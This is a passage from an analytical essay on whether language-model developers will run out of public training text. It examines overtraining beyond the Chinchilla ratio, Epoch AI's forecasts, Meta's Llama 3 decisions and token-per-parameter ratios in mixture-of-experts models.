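R is the avoidable loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, so a better model has a lower R and attracts more demand. S₀ sets the size of the market. The exponent q measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h measures how strongly they respond to price. (The paper uses r for q, but here r is the ratio.) If h is 1, customers spend the same total at any price, and if h is above 1, a lower price brings in more revenue. Villalobos and colleagues tried only values of h above 1.

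They chose q by working out when more training compute would raise profit. The loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so demand at a given price grows as C^(0.15q). Profit therefore rises with compute only if q is above 1/0.15, or about 7. The 0.15 matches the original Chinchilla coefficients. With the corrected coefficients, which the appendix uses elsewhere, the exponent is 0.18 and the threshold is 5.6.

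Three settings produced three different training policies:

| Response to quality (q) | Response to price (h) | Overtraining factor reported | Overtraining factor from the printed equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | close to 1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.4 | rises with compute, about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10.5 |

The last column comes from solving the equations directly, which takes only a few steps. The budget equation makes total costs equal to C₀, so profit is simply revenue minus a constant, PS − C₀. Replacing P by means of the demand equation shows that revenue is highest where S^(h−1) × R^(−q) is highest. At the best model size:

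(α × A/N^α − β × B/D^β) / R = (h − 1) / q

If h is 1, the right side is zero and the condition gives the Chinchilla ratio. As h rises, customers respond more to a low price, which favours a smaller model. As q rises, they care more about quality, which moves the best choice back towards the Chinchilla ratio. In the equations as printed, only a higher h favours overtraining, although Villalobos and colleagues write that a higher value of either exponent does.

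The reported levels may come from a numerical version of the model that differs from the printed one. The result for moderate overtraining doesn't depend much on this, because in the second setting the printed equations give only about 3% less revenue at fivefold overtraining than at the optimum. In the third setting, however, 100-fold overtraining earns about a fifth less than the optimum. The appendix therefore gives a good reason to expect 5- or 10-fold overtraining when customers are sensitive to price, and a weaker one to expect 100-fold.

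The model also leaves out the cost of gathering text. Villalobos and colleagues justify overtraining on the grounds that compute is currently scarcer than text, so using more text to save compute makes sense. They illustrate the limit of this argument with a developer that has 100 trillion tokens and 10^27 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the developer would run out of compute after about 58 trillion tokens. Above 60 tokens per parameter, or threefold overtraining, which is quite ordinary, it would run out of text first.

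### The dates and what to measure them from

Villalobos and colleagues called fivefold overtraining "a reasonable choice" and estimated that it would bring the bottleneck forward by a year. Their summary of the paper gives dates of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for 100-fold. These are one and three years before the headline median of 2028, close to the shifts of 1.0 and 2.9 years that the formula gives with a growing stock.

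The summary also charts the date of full use under the three profit-maximising policies, which ranges from 2025 to 2030. The chart uses only the compute projection, under which text lasts longer, so it has a later starting point than the headline forecast. Its five-year range therefore doesn't show how far overtraining would move the headline date.

This projection builds on one that Epoch AI published in 2022, in which the median estimate for the largest training run grows about 3.6 times a year, from 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025 to 10^28.67 in 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2030 figure corresponds to about 395 trillion tokens, almost exactly the effective stock expected by then. A nearly compute-optimal policy therefore gives 2030, the latest date on the chart. The median is 2028 when past dataset growth is given equal weight.

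With compute growing 3.6 times a year, 100-fold overtraining should bring the date forward by about 3.6 years, from 2030 to 2026. Some of the remaining gap may come from the third policy, because its overtraining factor keeps rising with compute and passes 100 before the text runs out. Fivefold overtraining should bring the date forward by only about 1.3 years, to late 2028, so the published date of 2027 fits the headline baseline better than the chart's baseline.

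The compute figures are also inconsistent. The paper says that a compute-optimal run would use the whole stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and a run with fivefold overtraining at about 6 × 10^27. The first figure is more than eight times the second, although fivefold overtraining should reduce the compute exactly fivefold. For 400 trillion tokens at 100 tokens per parameter, the formula gives:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^14)² / 100 ≈ 1 × 10^28 FLOP

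The most likely explanation is that the two published figures assume different stocks of text. With 300 trillion tokens, the 2024 estimate, the same calculation gives 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the published 6 × 10^27. The formula squares the number of tokens, so a stock a quarter smaller reduces the compute by 44%. Some reduction is justified because the stock would have had a year less to grow, but that lowers the result only to about 8 × 10^27.

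Although Villalobos and colleagues thought fivefold overtraining reasonable, they kept compute-optimal training as their main case because they were mostly interested in the most capable models, and compute-optimal training produces the most capable model for a given compute budget. They also noted that developers usually overtrain their smaller models most. By their count, Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 almost 100-fold and the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold. Overtraining has a larger downside near the limit of available compute, and the right amount depends on future demand, which is hard to predict.

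This is a sensible choice for a forecast about the largest run, since 100-fold overtraining would waste most of the compute. It is less convincing for moderate overtraining, which wastes much less. A developer that expects to serve its best model to hundreds of millions of people might well accept the equivalent of a 20% cut in training compute in exchange for a model with less than half the parameters. According to the paper's conclusion, full use could come one or two years earlier if developers do overtrain their largest models.

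### If the compute-optimal ratio is itself higher

Text could also run out sooner without any overtraining if 20 tokens per parameter is too low a baseline for today's models. Vladimir Nesov argues this in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), another LessWrong essay. His argument concerns mixture-of-experts models, which have many separate parts and run only a few of them for each token. The parameters that run, called active parameters, determine the compute needed per token, so N in C = 6ND counts only these.

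Nesov relies on experiments published in January 2025 that compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones. When one parameter in eight was active, the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times as high as in an ordinary model. With one in 32 active, it was about six times as high. Meta estimated an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for its largest Llama 3 model, which is not a mixture of experts. Multiplying this by six gives about 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with one parameter in 32 active.

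At that ratio, √(rC/6) reaches 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock, at only 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Nesov expected a training run to use in 2026. A run with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the endpoint of the 2024 forecast, would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Demand for text is 3.5 times higher than at a ratio of 20, so if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, runs would use the whole stock about 1.4 years earlier. With fivefold overtraining as well, a run would use it at 8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice Grok 4's compute.

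The figure of 240 is uncertain, as Nesov acknowledges, because it is the product of results from two sets of experiments with different models and data. Even for ordinary models, the optimal ratio is hard to estimate at this scale. "Musings on Text Data Wall" compares several developers' fits, which give broadly similar ratios in small experiments but diverge when extended to larger runs. At about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek's fit gives 12 tokens per parameter, Meta's gives 41, and that of Imbue, a small AI company, gives 154.

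Extrapolated to larger training runs, the three fits give very different forecasts. Under Imbue's fit, a compute-optimal run would need 400 trillion tokens at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The corresponding figure is about 1.6 × 10^28 under Meta's fit and about 1.3 × 10^29 under DeepSeek's, which is later than the 2024 forecast. The highest figure is over 40 times the lowest, a difference of more than two years if compute grows fivefold a year. Uncertainty about the right baseline therefore affects the date more than whether developers overtrain by a factor of 5. However, some of the difference between the fits may arise because the developers used different text.

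### Why the forecast still moved later

As overtraining spread, the forecast date for running out of high-quality text moved later, from 2024 in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) to 2028, mainly because the estimate of the usable stock grew about thirtyfold. According to the 2024 summary, filtered web pages accounted for a factor of five and repeated passes for another factor of two to five.

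The formula for years gained also works for supply. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, a thirtyfold increase in supply delays the date by 3.9 years, which accounts for the move from 2024 to 2028. To cancel that delay, developers would have to raise demand thirtyfold at fixed compute, which would take 900-fold overtraining under the square-root rule. Fivefold overtraining moves the date only about one year earlier. Even 100-fold overtraining, which multiplies demand by ten, moves it only to 2025, slightly later than the 2022 medians.

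The date would have moved further if the estimate of demand had stayed the same. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that language datasets were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in supply would have delayed the date by six and a half years. Their later estimate, a factor of 2.4 a year, shortens that delay by more than two years.

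The two forecasts also define usable text differently. In 2022, the researchers made a separate forecast for what they called low-quality text, which included most ordinary web writing. Its median date was 2032 if datasets kept growing at their past rate and 2040 if compute determined their growth. The 2024 forecast counted the best of this web text as usable, and its median of 2028 is later than the 2022 date for high-quality text but earlier than both 2022 dates for low-quality text.

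## The view that overtraining shows text was not in short supply

Forecasts of the data wall leave open whether developers were already short of text when they trained the models of 2023 and 2024. On a second view they were not, and the evidence is how they chose to spend their compute. The argument runs:

1. A developer with plenty of compute but too little text would build larger models on the text it has.
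2. Leading developers did the opposite and trained smaller models on more text.
3. Therefore compute was scarcer than text.

Villalobos and colleagues make this argument in the paper with their forecast. They write that overtraining is attractive for now because "compute is relatively scarce compared to data", but that if text becomes scarce relative to compute, researchers "might opt to undertrain increasingly large models".

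Thomas Scialom, who led the final stages of training for Meta's Llama 3, made a version of this argument on the podcast Latent Space in July 2024. He warned of a "Chinchilla trap", saying that the ratio is right for a company that wants the best possible result in a research paper but wrong for one that wants billions of people to use its model.

### What overtraining implies about the price of text

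The earlier formula for the cheapest model can include a price for text. Let w be what one more token of good text costs the developer, including the work of finding and filtering it, in units in which one operation costs 1. With S tokens served to users, the total bill is 6ND + 2NS + wD. The one-per-cent argument then gives, for the cheapest model of a given quality:

α × A/N^α = [(1 + S/3D) / (1 + w/6N)] × β × B/D^β

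More demand from users favours a smaller model and more text, while dearer text favours the reverse. The two effects cancel when 2NS = wD, so overtraining saves money only if:

2NS > wD

A developer that keeps its costs down will therefore overtrain only if it expects to spend more on serving the model than the text is worth to it. This supports the view that text was not in short supply, but overtraining shows only that the price of text was below a limit that rises with the number of users. A company with enough users might overtrain even if text were expensive.

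The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, shows how loose the limit can be. Under the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, this model is the cheapest choice for a developer that expects to serve about 190 trillion tokens, assuming text is free. (The figure falls to about 5 trillion if chips are as inefficient at generating answers as Sardana and colleagues assumed.) At twice that demand, the model would be the cheapest choice even if text cost four fifths as much as the compute needed to train on it.

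### The Llama 3 case

Llama 3 is the best evidence for this view, because Meta published the token counts and the study behind its largest model, and people at the company explained their choices.

In April 2024, Meta released versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (Meta, 2024). Meta estimated that the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for the smaller model was about 200 billion tokens, and trained it on 75 times as much. Both models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the text brought roughly the same gain. Meta gave the usual reason for training past the optimum, that smaller models are much more efficient to run.

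Some readers took the steady improvement as a sign that developers could go much further. The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* takes its title from a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. By "undertrained" he meant that most models were far from the point where more training stops helping, not that they were below the compute-optimal ratio. His remark concerns how much text models can absorb and doesn't address how much exists. A thousand times the Chinchilla amount for an 8-billion-parameter model would be 200 trillion tokens, or two thirds of the effective stock.

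The largest Llama 3 model followed in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose its size. Meta applied the fixed-budget method of Hoffmann and colleagues to models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Extending the fitted curve to the planned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

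That is 6% less text than the study recommended. The compute budget, rather than a shortage of text, explains nearly all of the gap. The recommended combination would take about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With that budget, a 402-billion-parameter model can process only about 15.8 trillion tokens.

A developer short of text would have trained a larger model on less of it. With only 7.5 trillion tokens and the same compute, Meta could have trained a model of about 840 billion parameters, at 9 tokens per parameter. A smaller cut in text would have done little harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that near the best model size, the loss changes little when a developer shifts compute between parameters and text, and that it changes even less at larger budgets. According to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the ratio of tokens to parameters saves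 29% of the text and does about as much harm as losing 4% of the compute. Meta passed up this saving, so it probably put a low value on the text.

The optimum is less certain than the two precise figures suggest. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small-model runs. The published equation for the curve, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, also gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. If the lower figure were right, the optimal model would have had about 600 billion parameters and Meta would have overtrained its flagship about twofold, which would make a shortage of text even less likely.

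### Why Meta stopped at 15 trillion tokens

If the models were still improving, Meta must have stopped training them for some reason other than a lack of benefit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, released on the same day as the first two models, Meta's chief executive said the company had expected the 70-billion-parameter model to level off, but "even by the end it was still learning", and Meta "probably could have fed it more tokens". He said Meta stopped because it had to choose between keeping its chips on that model and starting to test ideas for Llama 4. He also discussed what might limit progress more generally, citing the supply of chips, the cost of building and, above all, electricity.

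The numbers make his account plausible. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the flagship's compute budget. Doubling the model's training text would have taken the same amount again and, by the fitted formula, lowered its avoidable loss by about 6%. Meta was still training the flagship at the time, and Zuckerberg said this was taking up its chips.

Scialom told Latent Space much the same about the flagship, whose size depended partly on how much compute Meta had when the run began in January. He said the next generation would be bigger because the company was getting more chips.

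Meta also threw text away. Scialom called training on poor web pages "a waste of compute", and his colleagues used Llama 2 to help pick out the good ones. They cut back subjects over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. They also deleted repeated lines aggressively, even though this removed some good writing, because the models did better in tests. A new way of dividing text into tokens raised the average from 3.17 to 3.94 characters per token in English, so Meta could train on more text with the same compute. These choices make sense for a company trying to get the most out of its chips.

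A limited supply of chips is a poor explanation for why Meta stopped training the smallest model when it did, however. Training the 8-billion-parameter version on a second 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the flagship's compute. All three models used about 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta gives for its corpus, so the smallest may have stopped there because the text ran out. In Interconnects' *Llama 3*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from the release that "you should train on all the data you have" or fall behind competitors. Scialom also mentioned "the amount of tokens we have", alongside compute, when explaining how Meta chose the flagship's size.

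Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that Meta could have gone through the text again. A few repeated passes are almost as useful as fresh text, and Zuckerberg said that the 70-billion-parameter model would have kept improving if Meta had "rotated the high value tokens through again". Meta seems to have made only about one pass on average, though it repeated some material, including mathematics. If a lack of text had been holding back the 8-billion-parameter model, a second pass would have been an easy fix. It seems more likely that Meta stopped because cutting avoidable loss by about 3% wasn't worth the delay.

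Meta's flagship model is stronger evidence that text was not in short supply than the 8-billion-parameter model, which people usually cite because its ratio is so extreme. More text would hardly have changed how Meta trained the flagship, but it might have led the company to train the small model for longer.

### Repeating text before building a larger model

The argument's first step also has a weakness, because a developer that runs short of text can train on the same text again before building a larger model. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) advises developers in that position to put extra compute into repeating their text, rather than adding parameters, until the gains level off.

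Repeated text makes the tokens-per-parameter ratio harder to interpret, because repeats count as training tokens. The survey treats 5 unique tokens per parameter, read four times, as nearly equivalent to 20 read once, with a loss only about 0.5% higher. Similarly, a model trained on 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio, may have seen only 20 unique tokens per parameter. A high ratio is good evidence that text was plentiful only if most of the tokens are unique.

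The original premise becomes accurate later. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds to the Chinchilla formula a penalty for overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of repeated text and gets worse at predicting new text. Larger models overfit sooner, but under the fitted law, beyond a threshold that depends on the amount of text, more repetition does harm and compute is better spent on a larger model.

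The first premise should therefore be that a developer short of text will repeat it and then build larger models. The argument still holds for Meta, which did little of either. Researchers now often study text scarcity and overtraining separately. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which tests a way of preparing models before training them on ordinary text, compares results when text is scarce, when it is plentiful, and when developers overtrain to save on inference.

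### Present use and future supply

Even if Meta had plenty of text in 2024, that is little evidence of how long the supply will last. An approaching oil shortage can raise today's price because owners who expect higher prices can leave their oil in the ground. But training on a web page doesn't remove it, so developers gain nothing by saving it for a later model, and they would use text just as freely with three years' supply left as with thirty.

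The growth of training runs brings a shortage closer. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* considers a run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP, which half a million of Nvidia's B200 chips could complete in six months. At 60 tokens per parameter, it would need 260 trillion tokens, close to the whole effective stock. Scaling up from Meta's figure of 16.55 trillion tokens with its published exponent of 0.53 gives almost the same number, about 263 trillion, as the best amount of text for that run.

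The run would use 184 times as much compute as Llama 3's flagship. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that scale would take a little over three years. A developer could therefore start with plentiful text and end up using nearly all of it without changing policy.

Defenders can reply that their claim covers only past training runs, and that developers will adjust when text becomes more valuable. The first point is fair, but the second needs its own evidence, because a decision made when text was plentiful doesn't show how well the alternatives work. Text may already be scarce for some developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published two years after Llama 3's release, starts from the position that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck".

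### Developers that publish no token counts

The argument depends heavily on Meta because most leading developers keep these figures secret. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that OpenAI disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the training data when it released GPT-4.5 in 2025. Outsiders' estimates vary too much to settle the matter. In *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that a supposed run of 10^26 FLOP with 100 billion active parameters would need well over 100 trillion tokens, not 65 trillion (the formula gives 167 trillion).

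A defender of this view would say that closed developers have the same incentive as Meta to train small models for a long time, because they also serve enormous numbers of people. That is a reasonable guess for the models they sell most widely, but it is less convincing for their largest ones.

Statements from two of these companies suggest that text had become a greater constraint by 2025. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the model's team as saying, "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". The show notes to *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), a podcast episode with Sebastian Borgeaud, describe a shift from "infinite data" to a "data-limited regime". Borgeaud helped lead the main training of Google's Gemini 3 and was one of the Chinchilla researchers.

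GPT-4.5 may be an example of what the first premise predicts. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and so expensive to run that the company wasn't sure it would keep offering it to outside programmers. A developer with ample compute and limited text might well build such a model. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for making it so large, and without knowing how many tokens it was trained on, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was undertrained.

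The argument also depends on counting all text together, although a developer can have more ordinary web pages than it wants and too little mathematics or code. Defenders can answer that they mean the total amount, and that Meta could improve its mix by repeating the scarcer material. This is enough to defend the claim about Llama 3 as a whole, but more good mathematics might still have made the models better.

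### How both views can be true

The two views concern different questions, and Villalobos and colleagues hold both in the same appendix. They attribute overtraining to the scarcity of compute. That scarcity also helps explain why the stock of text would run out sooner, since developers use text faster when it is cheap compared with chips.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fits both views. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than three times as many tokens, but this was still only about 5% of the effective stock. If the largest models were overtrained to the same degree, they would exhaust the stock more than a year sooner.

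Llama 3 did little to bring forward the date when public text runs out. That date depends on the size of the largest training dataset, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model close to its own estimate of the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model has a far higher ratio because it is much smaller, and Meta trained it on no more text than the largest model.

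## How far models have really been overtrained

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that the number of training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Recent models were trained on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

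Under the square-root rule, a factor of 20 means using 4.5 times as much text for the same compute. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, public text would run out 1.7 years sooner. If the trend continued, the factor would pass 100 around the start of 2027. But the factor combines several changes, only some of which use more text.

A little of the growth came from starting below the Chinchilla ratio. At 3.1-fold a year, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises about 30-fold in three years, so a level of 400 in mid-2025 implies about 13 in mid-2022. Epoch AI's table of models lists BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from July 2022, at 2.2 tokens per parameter, and GLM-130B, from August 2022, at 3.1. Developers were therefore mostly correcting undertraining at first.

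### Ratios from 2022 to 2026

The next table combines Epoch AI's figures with developers' own. DeepSeek (2026) describes the two V4 models, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft then trained further to reason. The last row comes from NVIDIA's model page, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026). That model was released in August 2026 and is one of the newest with both figures public. In an ordinary (dense) model, every parameter is active, so the two ratios are the same.

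| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
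| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,636 | 153 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
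| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 31 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) | 3 billion | 30 billion | over 20 trillion | over 6,600 | over 660 |

From Llama 3 onwards, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters ranges from 39 to 60,000, a factor of about 1,600. The token counts range only from 14.8 to 36 trillion, a factor of 2.4, so nearly all of the variation in the ratio comes from model size.

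Outsiders can check the parameter counts of open-weight models. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic describes downloading the released files for several models and adding up the active parameters, leaving out the ones that turn tokens into numbers. It got 48.9 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.3 billion for Flash, almost exactly what DeepSeek reports.

Token counts are only roughly comparable between models because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. The Korean-English model in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other recent tokenizers in the report's comparison. The same text can therefore give a ratio of tokens to parameters at least 20% higher with one tokenizer than with another.

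It is also hard to tell how many of the tokens are unique. Epoch AI's table lists about one pass over the data for nearly every model, but Epoch notes that this is an assumption for Alibaba's Qwen-72B. The developers of Skywork-13B, a Chinese model from 2023, disclosed that they had 6 trillion tokens and trained on only about half of them, but few developers disclose this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

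### One corpus for a whole family

The most extreme ratios occur in small models trained on the same text as larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, illustrates overtraining with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, has a ratio of 214.

Alibaba went further with Qwen3, training every model in the family on 36 trillion tokens, including one with 0.6 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla standard, it overtrained this model 3,000-fold. Taken alone, that run follows the square-root rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a larger model on only about 0.66 trillion tokens, so overtraining multiplied the text used by 55. But this had no effect on the date when text runs out, because a family's demand for text is the size of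 its largest dataset, and Alibaba had already prepared the 36 trillion tokens for the larger models.

Sharing is also cheap. The 0.6-billion-parameter run took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 2% of what the dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 needed. Once a developer has paid to collect and filter a corpus, it has little reason to make a smaller one for its smallest model.

*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* describes it as puzzling that published small models had been trained on about as much text as published models near the Chinchilla ratio, although training the small models on far more would have taken little compute. The amounts may be similar because developers build a corpus for the large model and reuse it for the small ones.

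Not every family works like this. Google trained its smaller Gemma 3 models on less text. The 27-billion-parameter model used 14 trillion tokens, while the 1-billion-parameter model used 2 trillion, a seventh as many but about four times as many per parameter. Meta did the opposite with Llama 4 in 2025. It trained Scout, with 109 billion parameters, on about 40 trillion tokens, and Maverick, with 400 billion, on about 22 trillion. Both have 17 billion active parameters. Scout, the smaller model, therefore set the family's demand for data, although the tokens included images and video as well as text.

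The largest model in each family is therefore the better guide to demand for text. Until mid-2024, the largest dense models stayed near the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI lists Falcon-180B (2023) at 19 tokens per parameter, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024) at 26 and Llama 3.1 405B at 39. Developers whose largest dense model was smaller used more tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, or 248 per parameter, which is 12 times the Chinchilla ratio. No larger model in the family had already required that text, so this overtraining raised demand.

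### Active and total parameters

The ratios of the largest open models jumped at the end of 2024, because developers switched to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on 5% less text. Its ratio of tokens to active parameters is still ten times as high, since only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters run for each token. Its ratio per total parameter is 22, close to Chinchilla's. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, was trained on about as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to 484 tokens per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter.

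In the year between those two flagship releases, the number of training tokens per active parameter rose about twelvefold, although the amount of training text did not increase. The number per total parameter fell by more than half. Using the active-parameter ratio to measure demand for text will therefore overestimate that demand, while relying on the total-parameter ratio will lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that nobody overtrains large models any more.

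In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given token count towards compute, but the idle ones still help with other tokens. The model is therefore better than a dense one with the same number of active parameters, which changes the ratio at which overtraining begins.

Suppose a model has s parameters in total for each active one. If the idle parameters improved the model as much as the active ones, the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula would be A/(sN)^α, where N is the number of active parameters, and the compute per token would stay the same. With α and β about equal, the best ratio would then be 20 × s tokens per active parameter, or 20 per total parameter. If the idle parameters contributed nothing, the best ratio would be 20 tokens per active parameter.

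The experiments that Nesov relied on gave results between these extremes: about three times the dense ratio when s is 8, and about six times when it is 32. Both are close to the square root of s, which is 2.8 for 8 and 5.7 for 32. A rough rule for the best ratio is therefore:

D/N ≈ 20 × √s

Only two measurements support the rule, and the model's design probably matters too. Still, the rule gives a way to compare models that differ greatly in how many of their parameters are active.

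### Whether the best ratio is 20

The 20 in that rule is disputed, but it has held up well as a reading of the original experiments. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper didn't match the model designs printed beside them. Under the standard way of counting, all 50 counts were off, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at worst. They refitted the formula with three different sets of counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio fell slightly with scale, by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, although the uncertainty was large.

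Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by a constant moved the best ratio up or down but left it the same at every scale. Adding a constant had a larger effect, because it changes a small model's count proportionally more than a big model's. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters (the smallest model has 42 million), α moved between 0.20 and 0.48, enough to make the best ratio fall or rise with compute. A similar error could easily occur in practice, since some researchers count embedding parameters and others leave them out.

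This confirms what DeepMind's models and text imply and leaves open whether the same ratio suits other models, other text or much larger runs. The fits by DeepSeek, Meta and Imbue, which range from 12 to 154 tokens per parameter for large runs, disagree because of a small difference that grows with scale. If the best D grows as C^b, then the best N grows as C^(1−b), and so:

D/N ∝ C^(2b−1)

"Musings on Text Data Wall" puts the exponent b at 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for Meta and 0.59 for Imbue. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, near the top of the range that Hoffmann's team tested, all three fits give between 20 and 28 tokens per parameter. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP uses 13,000 times as much compute. That increase multiplies the ratio of tokens to parameters by about 0.57 if b is 0.47, by 1.8 if b is 0.53 and by 5.5 if b is 0.59.

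The training text may account for some of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on computer code from GitHub and found an exponent of 0.47, the same as DeepSeek's. Repeating the text also raised the best ratio in small experiments that the essay cites, to about 30 at 20 passes and about 40 at 60 passes.

Another reason to distrust any single figure is that many studies barely vary the ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines 24 published designs, and some of them used only one ratio in all their runs. In that case D is always r × N, and the formula becomes:

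L = E + A/N^α + B/(rN)^β

Both penalties now depend on N alone. If α and β are about equal, the penalties shrink at about the same rate, and no amount of data can show how much of the loss comes from each, which is what the best ratio depends on. Testing a wider range of ratios doesn't always help. One 2024 study of mixture-of-experts models used training ratios between about 8 and 488 but recommended ratios below 1, well outside the range tested.

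### Microsoft's yardstick

Microsoft AI estimates that the compute-optimal region for a recent design of its own is 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, and says it tests most design changes in that range. It normally trains its main models at 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter to get a more compact model "suitable for heavy inference needs".

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 865 tokens per parameter, which is 43 times the Chinchilla ratio but only 4 to 9 times the company's own estimate of the best ratio. A later stage, with more science, mathematics and code, added 3.55 trillion tokens and raised the ratio to 967. Microsoft's estimate seems to be a working rule, because each series of test models keeps the ratio constant while the size changes. This is a good way to compare designs, but it can't by itself locate the best ratio.

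The square-root rule for idle parameters gives some independent support for Microsoft's range. MAI-Base-1 has 28 total parameters for each active one, so the best ratio under the rule is about 105 if the starting point is 20 tokens per parameter, and about 210 if it is Meta's 40. These figures almost exactly match the ends of that range.

Applying the rule to the other models changes their overtraining factors a great deal:

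| Model | Total parameters per active one | Rough best ratio | Overtraining factor, measured from 20 | Overtraining factor, measured from the rough best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 112 | 24 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 85 | 20 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 114 | 34 | 5.9 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 28 | 105 | 43 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11 | 65 | 82 | 25 |
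| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 93 | 123 | 26 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10 | 63 | over 330 | over 100 |

A baseline of 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would halve the factors in the last column. Either way, developers have overtrained most of the largest open models by a single-digit factor and kept the extreme ratios for models that are cheap to run. The exception is Qwen3 235B, a flagship model with a factor of about 25.

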